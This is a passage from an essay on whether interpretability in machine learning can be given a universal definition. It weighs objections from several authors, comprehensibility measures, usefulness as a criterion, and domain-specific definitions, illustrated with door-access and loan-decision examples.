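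### Objections to a universal definition

According to Barbiero and colleagues, Kevin Murphy's 2023 textbook says that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. The usual reason is that interpretability depends on the user and the task. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) likewise argues that interpretability depends on the person and the domain, so restrictive definitions will miss it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that nobody knows what the correct explanation looks like, and that researchers instead measure several properties, such as sparsity, fidelity, and whether a person can run the model by hand, which can conflict with one another, as explanatory virtues do.

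The January paper replies that a definition can be universal and still refer to the user, as three of its four symmetries do. The June paper compares changing the premises for a new user to changing Euclid's postulates, which produces a different but consistent geometry. This answers the objection that people differ, but it makes only the template universal. The theory takes the user's mental models as given, so someone still has to find out which functions a doctor can reason about. The surrogate-model framework is universal in the same limited sense, because researchers have to supply the questions, the candidates and the measure of error. The change from four conditions to three within months suggests that even the template isn't settled.

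Another reply is that we can measure understanding. Christoph Molnar wrote that there is no mathematical definition of interpretability, and *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) responds with an existing definition of comprehensibility. A rule's comprehensibility for a group of people is the average accuracy with which they can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly, without looking at it again. We could measure this for a group of guards and the rule for the door. But guards can learn a false rule perfectly, so we would still need to test separately whether the rule correctly describes the network.

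Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that the demand for interpretability is confused, because people want it for other aims, such as preventing discrimination, and can often pursue those aims directly. The direct approach works well when we can test the model, as when an applicant asks whether a higher income would help. But some direct questions are themselves requests for explanations. An auditor who asks whether changing only protected features could flip a decision is asking whether the decision has a contrastive explanation made up of those features. And when the law requires a lender to give reasons, giving accurate reasons is itself the aim.

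Andrés Páez argued in 2019 that explainable AI should aim at understanding and judge explanations by their effect on their audience. On this view, a simplified account can help people understand a model even if it isn't strictly true, as idealised models do in science. "The door opens whenever there is a card" is such an account of the larger door. Some researchers in mechanistic interpretability have moved in a similar direction. Nanda and colleagues (2025), cited in the June paper, want to choose methods by whether they help solve problems on the way to safe artificial general intelligence.

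Usefulness is a good test of an explanation when the task has a measurable result, such as finding a bug, but a poor one when the audience can't tell whether the explanation worked. A rejected applicant might be satisfied with a false reason and spend a year paying off a debt that had not affected the model's decision.

### A separate definition for each use

If what counts as a good explanation depends on its use, researchers could write a separate definition for each use. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) proposes that experts in each industry list their constraints, and that a model counts as interpretable only if it meets all of them. Haufe and colleagues similarly want correctness defined for a specific purpose. Such definitions can be strict because each has to fit only one use.

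Definitions written for one field can include requirements that a general theory would leave out. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines interpretability for physicists to include whether others can query the model, see its code and parameters, read how its developers trained it, and retrain it. These requirements matter to a physicist who can't reproduce a result, but they won't help a loan applicant understand why a model rejected her application.

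If industries define "interpretable" differently, the same model could count as interpretable in one industry but not in another. A company that writes its own list of constraints could also choose ones that its model already meets. This would be harder if outside experts had to publish the list before the company trained the model. Stating the target, candidate class, correctness test and cost for each use would also show exactly where two definitions differ, even if no single definition suits both uses.
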